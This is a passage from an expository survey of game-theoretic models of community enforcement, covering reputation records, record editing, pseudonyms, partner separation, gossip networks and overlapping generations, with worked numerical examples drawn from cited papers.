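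This system can still fail if observers make independent errors. If misreadings are the only kind of mistake, anyone who sees an apparent violation concludes that they misread it and that nobody else saw one, so they would be punishing alone. Nobody punishes, and players can cheat freely. The system works again if people sometimes break the norm by accident and misreadings are rare in comparison. An observer who sees a violation then has good reason to think it happened and that others saw it too.

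### When a vaguer record works better

More detail in a record can make cooperation harder, as in Heller and Mohlin's model in *Observations on Cooperation*. If players see only what their partner did in at least two past matches, full cooperation is possible when g < ℓ. If they also see what the partner's opponents did, the condition becomes g < (1 + ℓ)/2. With g = 1.5 and ℓ = 1.8, the extra information makes full cooperation impossible.

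Players can't ignore this information, because it helps them predict what the partner will do. To deter cheating in this example, future partners would have to defect more than half the time after seeing a defection. Most defections would then come from ordinary players who were punishing someone. A player who had defected against a defector would look more likely to defect again than one who had defected against a cooperator. Punishers would therefore attract punishment, which would give people less reason to punish.

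In their model's best arrangement, players see only how their partner treated opponents who cooperated. This supports cooperation for all values of g and ℓ, because nobody sees a justified punishment.

Bhaskar and Thomas (2019), in *Community Enforcement of Trust with Bounded Memory*, find a different reason to withhold detail. In their main example, lenders decide whether to make a loan and borrowers then decide whether to repay, though some can't. Lenders can see a default only for a limited time. Such limits are common. In an earlier draft, *Community Enforcement of Trust* (2018), they note that a bankruptcy stays on US credit records for seven or ten years, depending on its type, and cite a finding that 90% of the 113 countries with credit bureaus limit how long bad information is kept on file.

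Suppose each borrower can take one loan a year, defaults stay on file for ten years, and lenders, who see the exact dates, are supposed to refuse anyone with a default on file. A borrower whose only default is ten years old will have a clean file next year. This borrower has as much to lose from defaulting again as someone who has never defaulted, and will therefore repay. A lender who realises this will make the loan, so exclusion lasts only nine years. The same reasoning then applies to borrowers with nine-year-old defaults, and so on, until lenders no longer exclude defaulters and borrowers have no reason to repay. Bhaskar and Thomas prove this for all equilibria that survive small random changes in payoffs.

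Suppose lenders learn only whether a borrower has defaulted in the last ten years. Let a year without credit cost the borrower 1, let defaulting gain 3, and let the discount factor δ be 0.9. Someone who defaulted last year already faces nine more years of exclusion. Another default would add only a tenth year, which costs 0.35 after discounting, so this borrower would default again. Someone whose default was ten years ago would lose about 5.9 by defaulting again, and so would repay. With these numbers, borrowers repay only if their last default was at least seven years ago. If defaults are spread evenly over the ten years, six out of ten borrowers with a default on record would default on a new loan, so a lender who can't tell them apart will usually refuse them all.

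Bhaskar and Thomas prove that this yes-or-no record always allows an equilibrium in which lenders exclude defaulters for only as long as needed to make borrowers repay, rounded to whole periods. If loans are very profitable, that equilibrium requires lenders to lend to some borrowers with bad files. Those who default again stay in the bad-file pool for longer, which makes it riskier and discourages further lending. Lenders may therefore earn little overall even though each repaid loan is very profitable.

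### Community or fixed partnership

Records can also be too vague. In the model of noisy dealings described earlier, Fudenberg and Wolitzky let players see which of their partner's past dealings succeeded, but not who was to blame for a failure. Since a dealing always fails if either side defects, a cooperator who defects against someone with a bad record adds a failure to their own record, and others may then shut them out.

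Two people who deal only with each other don't have this problem. Their cooperation ends only after their own dealings fail. If they are patient enough, their highest possible average payoff is

1 − g(1 − p)/p,

or 0 if this is negative, where p is the chance that an honest dealing succeeds. The table compares this with what a community can achieve when g = 0.2 and players stay long enough. In the last column, players can refuse a match, which pays both of them 0 and doesn't count as a failure.

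| Honest dealings that succeed | Fixed partnership | Community | Community with refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| 90% | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 60% | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0 | 0.64 |

The partnership always does better than the community if their dealings are equally valuable. A community can still be preferable if it offers something a single partner can't, such as a wider choice of specialists. To make up the difference, the community's dealings need to be only about 0.3% more valuable when 99% of honest dealings succeed, but about 4% more valuable when 90% succeed and nearly 50% more valuable when 60% succeed.

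If g is 0.5 instead of 0.2 and 90% of honest dealings succeed, the partnership earns 0.94 and the community earns 0.69, so dealings in the community would have to be about 36% more valuable to match the partnership.

Refusal helps because it lets people avoid a Bad partner without damaging their own records. Some matches still fall short because both partners need good records. With g = 0.2 and a 90% success rate, about 98% of players are in good standing, but only about 96% of matches pair two of them.

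If g is small enough, a community could in principle match a partnership even without refusals. Matched players would cooperate unless both had bad records, so honest players would never damage their records by punishing. But two players with bad records would both do better by cooperating, and if such pairs agreed to do so, a bad record would no longer carry any penalty.

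## Escaping a bad record: editing it, changing names and leaving

A record deters cheating only if the cheater can't escape it. A seller may be able to talk a customer into deleting a bad review, open a new account, or move on to a partner who has never heard of them.

### Editing the record

Pei (2025), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, studies a large population whose members can change their own records between rounds. Each interaction adds a signal about what the player did, such as a good or bad review. In one version of the model, players can only erase signals, as many as they like, and in another they can only add them. New partners see only the edited record and don't know how long the player has been in the population. Players survive each round with probability γ and, if they survive, discount the next round by δ, so their overall discount factor is γδ.

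Players who can erase signals can always keep their current record by deleting whatever the next interaction adds. Their prospects therefore never get worse, so the community can't punish them for cheating and can only reward them for cooperating. Each time a player cooperates, their prospects must improve by enough to make up for the g or ℓ they gave up. But nobody can earn more than 1 + g per round, so the improvements have to end, and a player whose record is already close to the best possible has no reason to cooperate.

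Let V be the average payoff per round that a player can expect from now on. Cooperating costs at least min{g, ℓ} in the current round, so it must raise V by at least min{g, ℓ} × (1 − γδ)/(γδ). Since V lies between 0 and 1 + g, the expected number of rounds in which a player cooperates, over a life of any length, is at most

(1 + g)/min{g, ℓ} × γδ/(1 − γδ).

With g = 0.2, ℓ = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, this is at most 108 rounds. Players therefore cooperate at most about 10% of the time if they stay for 1,000 rounds on average, and at most about 0.1% if they stay for 100,000.

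A longer life usually helps cooperation because players have more future payoffs to lose. But in Pei's model, a player with δ = 0.9 looks only about ten rounds ahead, however long they live. Players build a good record early, and a longer life only gives them more time to benefit from it afterward. Pei's result holds even for values of δ close to 1, provided that lifespans are long enough in comparison.

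Adding signals has the opposite effect. A player's prospects can never improve, because anyone who expected to do better with tomorrow's record would write that record today. The community can therefore motivate cooperation only by punishing defection. This works if signals are perfectly accurate, since players can refuse to cooperate with anyone whose record shows a defection, and nobody would add one to their own record. But if honest players sometimes get bad reviews, their prospects also get worse over time and never recover. Eventually they have too little left to lose to keep cooperating. If 1% of honest dealings and 99% of dishonest ones produce a bad review, the limit in the example rises from 108 rounds to about 10,700. Players must then live much longer before cooperation fails, but it still fails if they live long enough.

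Very short-lived players don't cooperate either, because they have too little future to care about. At intermediate lifespans, the outcome depends on whether g or ℓ is larger. If g < ℓ, the players' actions are complements, meaning that a player gives up less by cooperating when the partner cooperates too. If g > ℓ, they are substitutes. The table shows what is possible when records reflect only a player's own actions. The results for edited records cover equilibria that survive small random changes in payoffs, and the last row assumes noisy signals.

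| | Complements (g < ℓ) | Substitutes (g > ℓ) |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody can edit records** | Cooperation possible under some further conditions | No cooperation in strict equilibria |
| **Players can erase signals** | No cooperation | Some cooperation at intermediate lifespans |
| **Players can add signals** | Some cooperation at intermediate lifespans | No cooperation |

When players can erase signals, the usual advantage of complements becomes a disadvantage. The player with the best record has nothing more to gain, so they will certainly defect. With complements, players give up more by cooperating with a certain defector than with anyone else. They are therefore least willing to cooperate with the player who has the best record, so a good record is not worth earning. When players can add signals, the player with the worst record will certainly defect. With substitutes, partners have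 the most reason to cooperate with that player, so a bad record is no punishment.

When players can erase signals and g > ℓ, Pei sustains some cooperation by dividing players into juniors, who have no good signal, and seniors, who have at least one. Seniors always defect, while juniors cooperate with seniors and sometimes with each other. A junior who cooperates once becomes a senior and can exploit juniors from then on. With g = 0.2, ℓ = 0.1, δ = 0.9 and accurate signals, players cooperate about 45% of the time if they stay for two rounds on average, and about 10% of the time if they stay for ten. If they stay for more than about 99 rounds on average, cooperation stops because there are too few juniors to exploit to make becoming a senior worthwhile.

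A platform could respond by wiping randomly chosen records, which in effect shortens players' lives. This may help, but it can't produce full cooperation. Pei shows that when players can erase signals, the share of cooperation is at most 1 − exp(−(1 + g)/min{g, ℓ}), however long players live and however patient they are. With g = ℓ = 1, that is about 86%. It is not known whether long-lived players would still stop cooperating if they could add only a limited number of signals per round. Such a limit may be more realistic, since a shop can buy ten fake reviews more easily than ten thousand.

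### New names

Someone who can't edit a record may still abandon it and return under a new name, which is known as whitewashing. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, study a prisoner's dilemma with g = ℓ = 1 in which the full history of every name is public but new names are free. Players meet a random partner each round, survive with probability γ, and don't otherwise discount the future.

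If players had to keep their names, one round of punishment would be enough to deter long-lived players from cheating, as with the Good and Bad labels. But when players can change names freely, a cheat can avoid punishment by returning as a newcomer, so a known cheat can never do worse than a newcomer. If veterans treated newcomers as well as they treat each other, cheating would have no consequences.

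Friedman and Resnick's solution is to treat newcomers worse than veterans. When a veteran meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates, while the veteran defects with probability q. All other pairs cooperate, and a newcomer who follows the rules becomes a veteran after one round.

In a large population without mistakes, a share 1 − γ of players are newcomers. A newcomer can expect 1 − 2γq in the first round, while a veteran can expect 1 + (1 − γ)q. The difference is (1 + γ)q. A cheat gains 1 now and, if they survive, loses this difference in the next round, so dues deter cheating when

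γ(1 + γ)q ≥ 1.

With γ = 0.9, veterans must defect against newcomers about 58.5% of the time. A newcomer can then expect about −0.05 in the first round. The average payoff across the population is

1 − (1 − γ)/(1 + γ),

or about 0.95, compared with 1 under full cooperation. With γ = 0.99, it is 0.995. Over a lifetime, each player loses only about half of what one round of cooperation is worth, so dues are expensive mainly in communities where people come and go quickly.

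Newcomers also get worse terms in real markets. Friedman and Resnick give the example of eBay sellers who ship immediately to established buyers but wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear. When people trade cards for the game *Magic*, the trader without a reputation has to send their card first.

If a large community collected dues from newcomers only in the round after someone cheats, newcomers would still almost always have to pay, because players sometimes make mistakes. Without mistakes, nobody would cheat and nobody would pay. But among 1,000 players who each make a mistake 1% of the time, fewer than one round in 20,000 passes without a defection.

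Friedman and Resnick prove that when mistakes are rare but the population is large enough for someone to make one in almost every round, no equilibrium does appreciably better than dues. Veterans have to be better off than newcomers, and dues achieve this with the smallest total loss. When a veteran defects against a newcomer, the newcomer loses 2 but the veteran gains 1. If newcomers defected against each other, their losses would benefit nobody.

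In a laboratory market, buyers trusted sellers less, and sellers were less trustworthy, when sellers could erase their ratings and start again (Wibral 2015, *Identity changes and the efficiency of reputation systems*). Buyers particularly distrusted new sellers.

An entry fee for each new name is a more direct form of dues. Since the fee only transfers money, it need not waste anything, and veterans can cooperate with newcomers immediately. But people value money differently. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, players stay for ten rounds on average, and a given sum matters a hundred times more to poor players than to rich ones. The fee would have to be about 111 to deter a rich player from cheating and buying a new name. A poor player can expect to gain only 10 from a lifetime of cooperation and so would never join. Sharing the fees among existing members would return some of the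 money, but people who expected to leave early would still lose out, and others might stay just to collect payments.

Friedman and Resnick prefer to let people commit to a single name. A trusted intermediary would issue each person at most one special identifier for a given community, such as a group of online support forums. Players would cooperate with people who have these identifiers and defect against everyone else, so everyone would choose to get one. A cheat who stayed in the community could then no longer escape punishment by taking a new name.

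The intermediary doesn't need to know who uses which name. Friedman and Resnick compare the procedure to putting a letter and a sheet of carbon paper in an envelope. The applicant writes a new name on the letter, seals the envelope and signs the outside. The intermediary checks that this person hasn't applied before and signs the envelope too, and the carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter. The applicant can then show others a signed letter bearing a name the intermediary never saw. An encryption technique called a blind signature does the same electronically. The intermediary might still guess who someone is if a new name appears right after they apply, so applicants should wait before using it. The intermediary must also be able to tell when the same person applies twice.

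### Leaving a partner

Cheats don't need a new name if nobody passes on information about them. Suppose that either partner can leave at any time to find someone new. If everyone cooperated with new partners immediately, a player could cheat and leave every round, earning 1 + g each time. *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara, 2008) proves that there is therefore no equilibrium in which everyone cooperates at a first meeting.

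The usual remedy is to make new partners wait before they cooperate. They defect for the first T rounds and then cooperate for as long as they stay together, and any deviation ends the relationship. Wolitzky analyses a simple version in which the two partners always leave the population at the same time, so someone who never cheats has to wait only once. Players again discount the future only because they might not survive to the next round.

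A newcomer earns 0 for T rounds and 1 in every later round. Averaged over a lifetime, this is worth

(1 − γ)(γᵀ + γᵀ⁺¹ + …) = γᵀ.

Someone whose relationship has reached the cooperative stage can expect an average of 1 by remaining loyal. A cheat gets 1 + g in the current round, which contributes (1 − γ)(1 + g) to the average. If they survive, they start again as a newcomer, which contributes γ × γᵀ. Loyalty is at least as good when 1 ≥ (1 − γ)(1 + g) + γᵀ⁺¹, or

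γᵀ⁺¹ ≤ γ − (1 − γ)g.

With γ = 0.9 and g = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.85. One round of waiting is enough because 0.9² = 0.81 is below this, and the newcomer's average payoff is 0.9. With g = 1.5, the right-hand side falls to 0.75, so one round is not enough. Two rounds are enough because 0.9³ is about 0.73, and the newcomer's average payoff is 0.81.

The same condition is equivalent to γ + γ² + … + γᵀ ≥ g, which means that the rounds of cooperation a cheat misses must be worth at least as much as the gain from cheating. At γ = 0.9, the sum approaches 9 as T increases. A fixed pair can also resist temptations up to 9, so the freedom to leave barely reduces the range of temptations that players can resist. But resisting a large temptation requires a long wait. With g = 8, new partners must wait 21 rounds, and a newcomer's average payoff is only 0.11.

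Waiting also wastes more than dues do, because partners who defect against each other both lose, while dues go partly to veterans. In the game with g = ℓ = 1 and γ = 0.9, new partners need to wait two rounds, which gives an average payoff of 0.81, compared with about 0.95 under dues.

Some of this waste is avoidable. Ghosh and Ray (2023), in *The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements*, let partners adjust how much is at stake. With γ = 0.9 and g = 0.5, a new pair can cooperate from the start if the first dealing is 44% of the normal size. This still deters cheating, as a full round of waiting is meant to, and raises the newcomer's average payoff from 0.9 to 0.944. Information can also help, even if nobody can verify it. In *Voluntarily Separable Prisoner's Dilemma with Reference Letters*, players can write a reference for a partner once they have begun to cooperate. New partners can't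 check the letter's contents, but its existence is enough to shorten the wait.

Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara give a numerical example of a stable population in which about 88% of players cooperate immediately. The rest defect in the first round, then cooperate with partners who did the same. When the two types meet, the defector exploits the cooperator and they separate. The risk of such a meeting discourages players from leaving a good partner, and average payoffs are higher than if everyone began with a round of defection.

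### Why bad partners can help

Even when waiting deters individual cheats, a new pair would be better off skipping it, as long as everyone else waited. Both partners would still have a reason to be loyal, because a cheat would have to wait with their next partner. But if every pair reasoned this way, nobody would wait and cheating would be worthwhile. Expensive gifts at the start of a relationship have the same weakness.

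*Cooperation in Community Interaction without Information Flows* (Ghosh and Ray, 1996) shows that cooperation can survive if some people are so impatient that they always cheat, because they make it risky to look for a new partner.

Suppose that a share π of the people looking for partners are patient and the rest always defect. Someone who repeatedly cheats and leaves earns 1 + g from patient partners and nothing from the others, or π(1 + g) on average. A very patient player who keeps looking until they find another patient player, then stays, earns about 1. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

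π(1 + g) < 1.

With g = 0.5, more than a third of the people looking for partners must be bad. If players weigh the next round by 0.9 instead and ℓ = 0.1, patient players can cooperate from the first meeting if between about 38% and 99% of potential partners are bad. With fewer bad partners, players gain by cheating, and with more, cooperating with a stranger is too risky. These are shares of the people looking for partners. Bad types are always looking because nobody stays with them, so a much smaller share of the whole population may be enough.

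Bad types can also give each pair its own reason to start small. If ℓ = 3 and half of potential partners are bad, cooperating with a stranger at full stakes loses 1 on average. A patient player would rather start with a very small transaction and raise the stakes if it goes well. The pair would not want to skip this test, but would gladly skip a wait that only discouraged cheating elsewhere. Ghosh and Ray connect this to the small "testing loans" that lenders make to new borrowers.

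The 2023 paper shows that when enough people are bad, the arrangement that pairs choose for themselves is also the best one available to patient players as a group. Patient players still earn no more than they could in a population without bad types if everyone followed the best possible waiting rule. But bad types give pairs a reason to be careful without such a rule. Making some of the bad types patient can therefore destroy cooperation, because cheats can then find new victims too easily.

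Committed defectors had the opposite effect under anonymous random matching, because a rational player could imitate them and keep meeting cooperators. Here, a player who imitates a bad type loses their partner and has to search for a new one among the real bad types.

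## Gossip and networks: how news of cheating travels

Someone who cheats a partner and leaves escapes punishment only if the victim can't warn the next partner. In most communities, people see some of what their neighbours do and hear about some of the rest. So whether someone gains by cheating depends on who is connected to whom, and on whether people who know about it want to tell others.

### Watching the neighbours

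*Cooperation with Network Monitoring* (Wolitzky 2012) models a group whose members decide each round how much to contribute to something that benefits everyone, such as a village school. Members see only what their neighbours in a fixed network contribute. A contribution of x costs the contributor x and gives every other member f(x), which rises more and more slowly as x grows. Each member contributes an agreed amount until they see a neighbour fall short, and nothing after that.

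If player i stops contributing, the immediate neighbours stop one round later, their neighbours a round after that, and so on. A player j who is d(i,j) links away stops after d(i,j) rounds. Player i saves xᵢ in every round but loses f(xⱼ) in every round after player j has stopped. The most that the group can get player i to contribute is therefore

xᵢ = the sum, over all other players j, of δ^d(i,j) × f(xⱼ).

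Wolitzky proves that no other plan sustains higher contributions on a fixed network. Punishment is credible because players at these levels are exactly indifferent between contributing and cheating, as in Ellison's fix to the contagion strategy.

Take four people with f(x) = √x and δ = 0.5. In a ring, everyone has two neighbours and one person two links away, so x = (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25)√x, which gives x = 1.56. In a line, the two people at the ends and the two in the middle contribute different amounts:

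end = 0.75√middle + 0.125√end

middle = 0.5√middle + 0.75√end

The table gives the solution, along with the case in which everyone sees everyone. Average payoffs are highest when each person contributes 2.25.

| | Contribution | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| **Line, at an end** | 0.99 | 2.30 |
| **Line, in the middle** | 1.32 | 1.81 |
| **Ring** | 1.56 | 2.19 |
| **Everyone sees everyone** | 2.25 | 2.25 |

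Joining the two ends of the line to form a ring raises the contributions of the people in the middle from 1.32 to 1.56, even though they gain no new neighbours and are no closer to anyone than before. The people at the ends now contribute more, so the others have more to lose by cheating. Wolitzky proves that adding a link never lowers the most that anyone can be made to contribute.

The people in the middle of the line contribute more because news of their cheating reaches the others sooner. In general, a player can be made to contribute more if they have more neighbours, if those neighbours have more neighbours, and so on. This doesn't always determine who contributes more. In Wolitzky's bow-tie example, two groups of three people are joined through a seventh person in the centre. The person linking each group to the centre has three neighbours and the centre has two, but the centre can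 reach more people within two links. At δ = 0.4 the linking person contributes slightly more (1.85 against 1.84), and at δ = 0.5 the centre does (3.48 against 3.43), because more patient players care more about punishments that arrive later.

People can sometimes gain by having fewer connections. Someone in the ring who cut one link would become the end of a line, and their payoff would rise from 2.19 to 2.30, because they could contribute less and still benefit from everyone else's contributions. If people benefit only from their neighbours' contributions, cutting a link never raises their payoff.

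In large groups, the shape of the network matters even more. In a ring of 101 people with δ = 0.9, the group can sustain a contribution of about 321 per person. Adding 900 people raises this only to 324, although the efficient contribution rises from 2,500 to 250,000. News takes so long to travel around the ring that players hardly care about punishment by distant members. If everyone could observe everyone else, the group could sustain the efficient contribution at any δ of at least 0.5.

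### Why tight groups do best

Ali and Miller (2013), in *Enforcing Cooperation in Networked Societies*, study networks in which each pair of partners meets at random times and chooses the stakes, s. Each partner gets s if both cooperate, and a partner who defects against a cooperator gets s + s². Larger deals are therefore more valuable but also more tempting to cheat on.

Let s be the stakes and m the number of future meetings a pair can expect, with later meetings discounted. The gain from cheating is s² and the loss is ms, so a pair that relies only on its own relationship can sustain stakes of up to m.

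Now suppose that Ann, Bob and Carol are all partners of each other and use contagion. If Ann cheats Bob, he will cheat Carol when they next meet, and Carol will then defect against Ann. Ann can exploit Carol only if she gets to her before Bob does. The chance of this, after discounting, is m/(1 + 2m), or about 0.48. Ann is therefore honest if

(s + s²) × (1 + m/(1 + 2m)) ≤ s + 2ms,

which allows stakes of up to 13.2. If all three could see everything, the limit would be 20.

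In a ring of four, the news must pass through two people before it reaches Ann's other partner, and the limit is 11.3. In a ring of six, the limit is 10.3, and as the ring grows, it falls towards 10, the limit for a pair on its own.

If Bob and Carol never meet, the limit is exactly 10, because cheating Bob has no effect on Ann's dealings with Carol. In the school example, by contrast, even people linked in a line could sustain more cooperation than neighbours could enforce alone, because anyone who stopped contributing hurt the cheat, however far away they were. When dealings are separate, only the cheat's own partners can punish, so news of the cheating has to reach them by a route that doesn't go through the cheat.

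Ali and Miller prove that if nobody can have more than a given number of partners, the best network consists of separate cliques, groups in which everyone deals with everyone else. A clique keeps the routes between a person's partners as short as possible. The result holds for any level of patience, provided that play on the equilibrium path doesn't change over time. It also depends on people meeting one at a time. If Ann could cheat Bob and Carol at the same moment, both her gain and her loss would double, so the network would not strengthen her incentive to cooperate.

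The comparison matters most when people are only moderately patient. Nava notes in a survey of repeated games on networks that a network's shape is usually irrelevant if people interact frequently enough.

A field experiment suggests that close groups need less formal supervision. Iacobelli and Singh (2022), in *Endogenous Institutions*, mapped the social networks of 19 villages in Nepal and had groups of three play a contribution game. Socially close groups were 40 percentage points less likely to choose a monitor. Letting groups choose their monitoring democratically, instead of assigning it, raised cooperation by up to 22%, but only in groups with sparse ties. Close groups may have expected gossip to replace the monitor, though friends may also care more about each other.

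### Telling each partner about everyone

People who always defect make almost all cooperation impossible in a large population where any two people rarely meet and communicate only through their actions. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that cooperation becomes possible again if partners can talk before each interaction.

In their simplest plan, each player keeps a blacklist of people believed to have defected against a rational player. Partners share and update their lists, then defect against anyone listed and cooperate with everyone else. One conversation can cover the whole population, so news about thousands of cheats spreads at the same time.

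Suppose a million people each have a discount factor of 0.999. Any two of them meet so rarely that personal retaliation deters cheating only when the gain from it, g, is at most about 0.001. With gossip, most people hear about a cheat within about twenty rounds. The cheat gains g from each of roughly twenty partners and then loses future cooperation worth about 980. Committed defectors also do little harm. If they make up 1% of the population, a rational player can expect to be cheated only about 0.2 times before everyone knows who the defectors are.

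In general, (1 − δ) log N has to be small, as it does for contagion without committed defectors. Talking spreads news no faster than contagion does, but it lets players learn who cheated.

The amount of talking is less realistic, since two people would have to share what they know about a million others before each dealing. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that a fixed number of extra facts per round, such as what ten randomly chosen people did last, wouldn't be enough to sustain cooperation in a large population if pairs rarely met. Their result doesn't cover facts about a player's next partner, which are much more useful.

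Ahn and Suominen (1999) study this more focused kind of gossip in *Word-of-Mouth Communication and Community Enforcement*. Buyers watch some of each other's purchases, and before buying, each hears about the seller from several other buyers. The number of informants a buyer needs grows only with the square root of the population. Suppose a market has 10,000 sellers and 10,000 buyers, 100 other buyers watch each sale, and each buyer has 100 informants. If a seller cheated in some earlier round, the chance that the next buyer or one of the informants saw it is nearly two in three. In a market with a million of each, the chance is about the same if 1,000 buyers watch each sale and each buyer has 1,000 informants, although the informants are then only 0.1% of the buyers instead of 1%.

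Buyers have to make an effort to keep up such contacts, however, and they wouldn't bother if every seller were honest. Ahn and Suominen show that in a large market where contacts take effort, some sellers must therefore supply low quality in any equilibrium. If contacts take too much effort, gossip is worthwhile only when so many sellers cheat that buyers would stop trying unknown sellers, so trade collapses.

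### Why tell the truth?

Under the blacklist plan, what a player reports about others doesn't affect how anyone treats that player. Players therefore have no reason to lie, but also no reason to tell the truth, so a grudge or the wish to do a friend a small favour could be enough to make them lie.

The plan is also only an approximate equilibrium. Suppose a player learns that almost everyone is a committed defector and that only one other person is rational. The two will meet about once in a million rounds, so they have no reason to cooperate. This situation is extremely unlikely, but players may also worry about what others believe, and about what others think they believe, so cooperation can break down even when nobody thinks rational players are scarce.

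In Sugaya and Wolitzky's exact equilibrium, players avoid this by cooperating only once they have learned that enough others are rational. Players who failed to learn this are excused for defecting. To check whether someone has this excuse, others need reports that this person can't manipulate, so each piece of gossip comes with its sources. For example, a player might say that Alice heard from Bob that Carol had cheated David. When judging Carol, listeners rely only on reports that reached them without passing through her. The people who report on Carol gain nothing by lying, because their own payoffs don't depend on whether she is rewarded.

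In a fixed network, news may have only one route, so a single person can block it. If people are connected in a line, the second person can keep everyone else from learning how the first behaved. In a ring, the news can still travel the other way. Wolitzky notes in a survey that folk theorems for networks therefore typically require that the rest of the network stay connected if any one person is removed.

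### Why a victim may keep quiet

Ali and Miller (2016), in *Ostracism and Forgiveness*, find a stronger motive for hiding the truth. In the earlier example with m = 10, Ann, Bob and Carol now tell each other about cheats and ostracise them permanently. They can hide what happened to them but can't make anything up. If Bob always told Carol that Ann had cheated him, ostracism would deter Ann from cheating at stakes of up to 13.2.

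But if Ann cheats Bob and he then meets Carol, he will keep quiet about it and cheat Carol too, because he gains more that way than by telling her. If he tells her, both of them will stop dealing with Ann. They will then have only each other, and can sustain stakes of only 10. That is worth 10 to Bob now and 100 in later meetings, or 110 in total. If he says nothing, Carol will still cooperate at stakes of 13.2, and he can cheat her for 13.2 + 13.2², or about 188.

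Bob will tell the truth only if the stakes are no higher than 10, but at those stakes each pair could cooperate without anyone else's help. Ali and Miller prove that permanent ostracism never supports more cooperation than separate pairs could achieve on their own, whatever the size of the community. In a larger group, someone who has been cheated by everyone except Carol faces the same temptation, and an exact equilibrium has to allow for that case.

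Contagion without communication sustains stakes of 13.2 in the same triangle, so permanent ostracism does worse than this cruder punishment. Contagion doesn't depend on Bob being honest with Carol, because it punishes Ann by having Bob cheat Carol.

The remedy is to forgive Ann eventually. Bob can then expect to deal with her again, but if he cheats Carol, he will have to wait to be forgiven himself. He still has something to lose with both partners, so honesty is worthwhile at higher stakes. A shorter punishment deters Ann less, but this matters less than getting Bob to report her. Ali and Miller prove that temporary ostracism can do strictly better than permanent ostracism if people are patient enough or the community is large enough.

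Lippert and Spagnolo (2011), in *Networks of relations and Word-of-Mouth Communication*, find that contagion has a similar problem when people can talk, because it discourages them from passing on information and so delays punishment. As Wolitzky explains, someone who knows that cooperation is over for good has no reason to warn anybody, but may do so if cooperation will resume.

### Containing the damage

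Even if everyone knows about a cheat, the cheat's other friends may not want to give up a valuable relationship. Jackson, Rodriguez-Barraquer and Tan (2012, described in Wolitzky's survey) ask which networks can sustain cooperation despite this. In their model, people occasionally have a chance to do a neighbour a favour, and everyone sees whether they do. Someone who refuses loses the link to that neighbour permanently, but the remaining links break only if they can no longer support favours.

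Suppose people will do a favour only if they would lose at least two links by refusing. In a ring of four people, if Ann refuses Bob, their link breaks and each has only one left. Neither would now do a favour for their remaining neighbour, so those links break too. The other two people then have only each other, and their link also breaks, although neither did anything wrong or was linked to both Ann and Bob.

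In a triangle of Ann, Bob and Carol, a refusal destroys all three links but no others. If Carol also belongs to a triangle with Dan and Eve, that triangle survives because each member still has two links to lose within it. Jackson and colleagues show that to contain damage in this way, a network must consist of small cliques that overlap only at individual people, a structure they call a social quilt. If it took the loss of three links to deter a refusal, the cliques would have four members.

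In a social quilt, any two linked people have at least one friend in common. Jackson and colleagues found that this was true of most links in survey data from a sample of Indian villages. The finding fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, since people often meet through mutual friends, and relatives and neighbours tend to know the same people. The theory also assumes that the two people involved in a refusal can never reconcile. Wolitzky notes that when Ali, Miller and Yang (2017) dropped this assumption, far more kinds of network could sustain cooperation.

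### Friends as collateral

Karlan and colleagues (2009) apply a similar idea to borrowing. In their model, as Wolitzky describes it, each relationship has a fixed value. A borrower who defaults loses the relationship with the lender, and may also lose mutual friends who side with the lender. But the borrower can try to pay those friends not to side with the lender.

Suppose Ana wants to borrow from Luis, and Rosa is a friend of both. Ana's friendship with Luis is worth 20, Ana's with Rosa is worth 60, and Rosa's with Luis is worth 30. If Ana would lose both friendships by defaulting, she would repay up to 80. But she could default and keep Rosa's friendship by giving Rosa 30 to make up for the loss of Rosa's friendship with Luis. Ana would then lose only 20 + 30 = 50 by defaulting, so Luis can safely lend her only 50.

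This limit is the maximum flow from Ana to Luis, the most water that could run between them if each friendship were a pipe with a capacity equal to its value. The direct pipe carries 20, and the route through Rosa carries 30, the capacity of its narrower pipe, which joins Rosa and Luis. Ana could borrow 60 if Rosa and Luis's friendship rose in value from 30 to 40, but a closer friendship with Rosa would not raise her limit.

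Karlan and colleagues tested this in two shantytown communities in Lima, Peru, with several hundred residents. They asked people to name up to ten others they spent the most time with in an average week, and the friends they had borrowed money from in the past year. They measured a relationship's value by time spent together, and found that indirect connections mattered about as much for borrowing as direct ones. They also found that the weakest link in an indirect connection largely determined how much it helped.

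The weakest-link result is more informative than a general tendency to borrow from friends, which affection alone could explain. But it would also arise if mutual friends helped mainly by vouching for the borrower's character, since a lender learns little from someone they barely know. The survey data can't easily separate the threat of losing friends from the information friends provide.

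## Overlapping generations: cooperation when members come and go

Every punishment described so far lowers the cheat's future payoff, so it can't deter someone who has no future in the community, such as a borrower about to leave town for good. Models with random lifespans avoid this problem, because a player who survives each round with the same probability γ never knows which round will be the last. But employees usually know when they will retire, and politicians know when they will reach a term limit.

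If everyone leaves at the same time, shirking in the final period leads to shirking in every earlier one. Suppose four colleagues work together for four years and then disband. In the fourth year, nobody has anything to lose by shirking, so they all shirk. Since they will do so whatever happened earlier, nobody has anything to lose by shirking in the third year either, and the same reasoning applies to the second year and the first.

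### Rewarding the old with the work of the young

Cremer (1986), in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, argued that people with finite lives cooperate more if they belong to an organisation that continues indefinitely. Dickson and Shepsle, in *Working and Shirking*, analyse a model simple enough to work through with numbers.

Suppose one person joins an organisation each year and stays for four years, so there are always four members. Each year, every member either works or shirks. A member who works gives up 2 units of payoff and produces 1 unit for each of the four members, including themselves. In any one year, a member does better by shirking, but all four are better off if everyone works than if nobody does.

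The members agree to work for their first three years and take the fourth off. If anyone shirks during their first three years, nobody ever works again. With three people working, each member receives 3, which leaves each worker with 1 after subtracting the effort of working.

| Year of service | Total from now on if loyal | Total if shirking now |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 6 | 2 |
| **2** | 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 | 2 |
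| **3** | 1 + 3 = 4 | 2 |
| **4** | 3 (no work required) | – |

A third-year member who shirks gains 1 now but loses the 3 they would have received in their final year. The others' threat to stop working is credible because, once everyone else has stopped, a member who works gives up 2 and gets back only 1.

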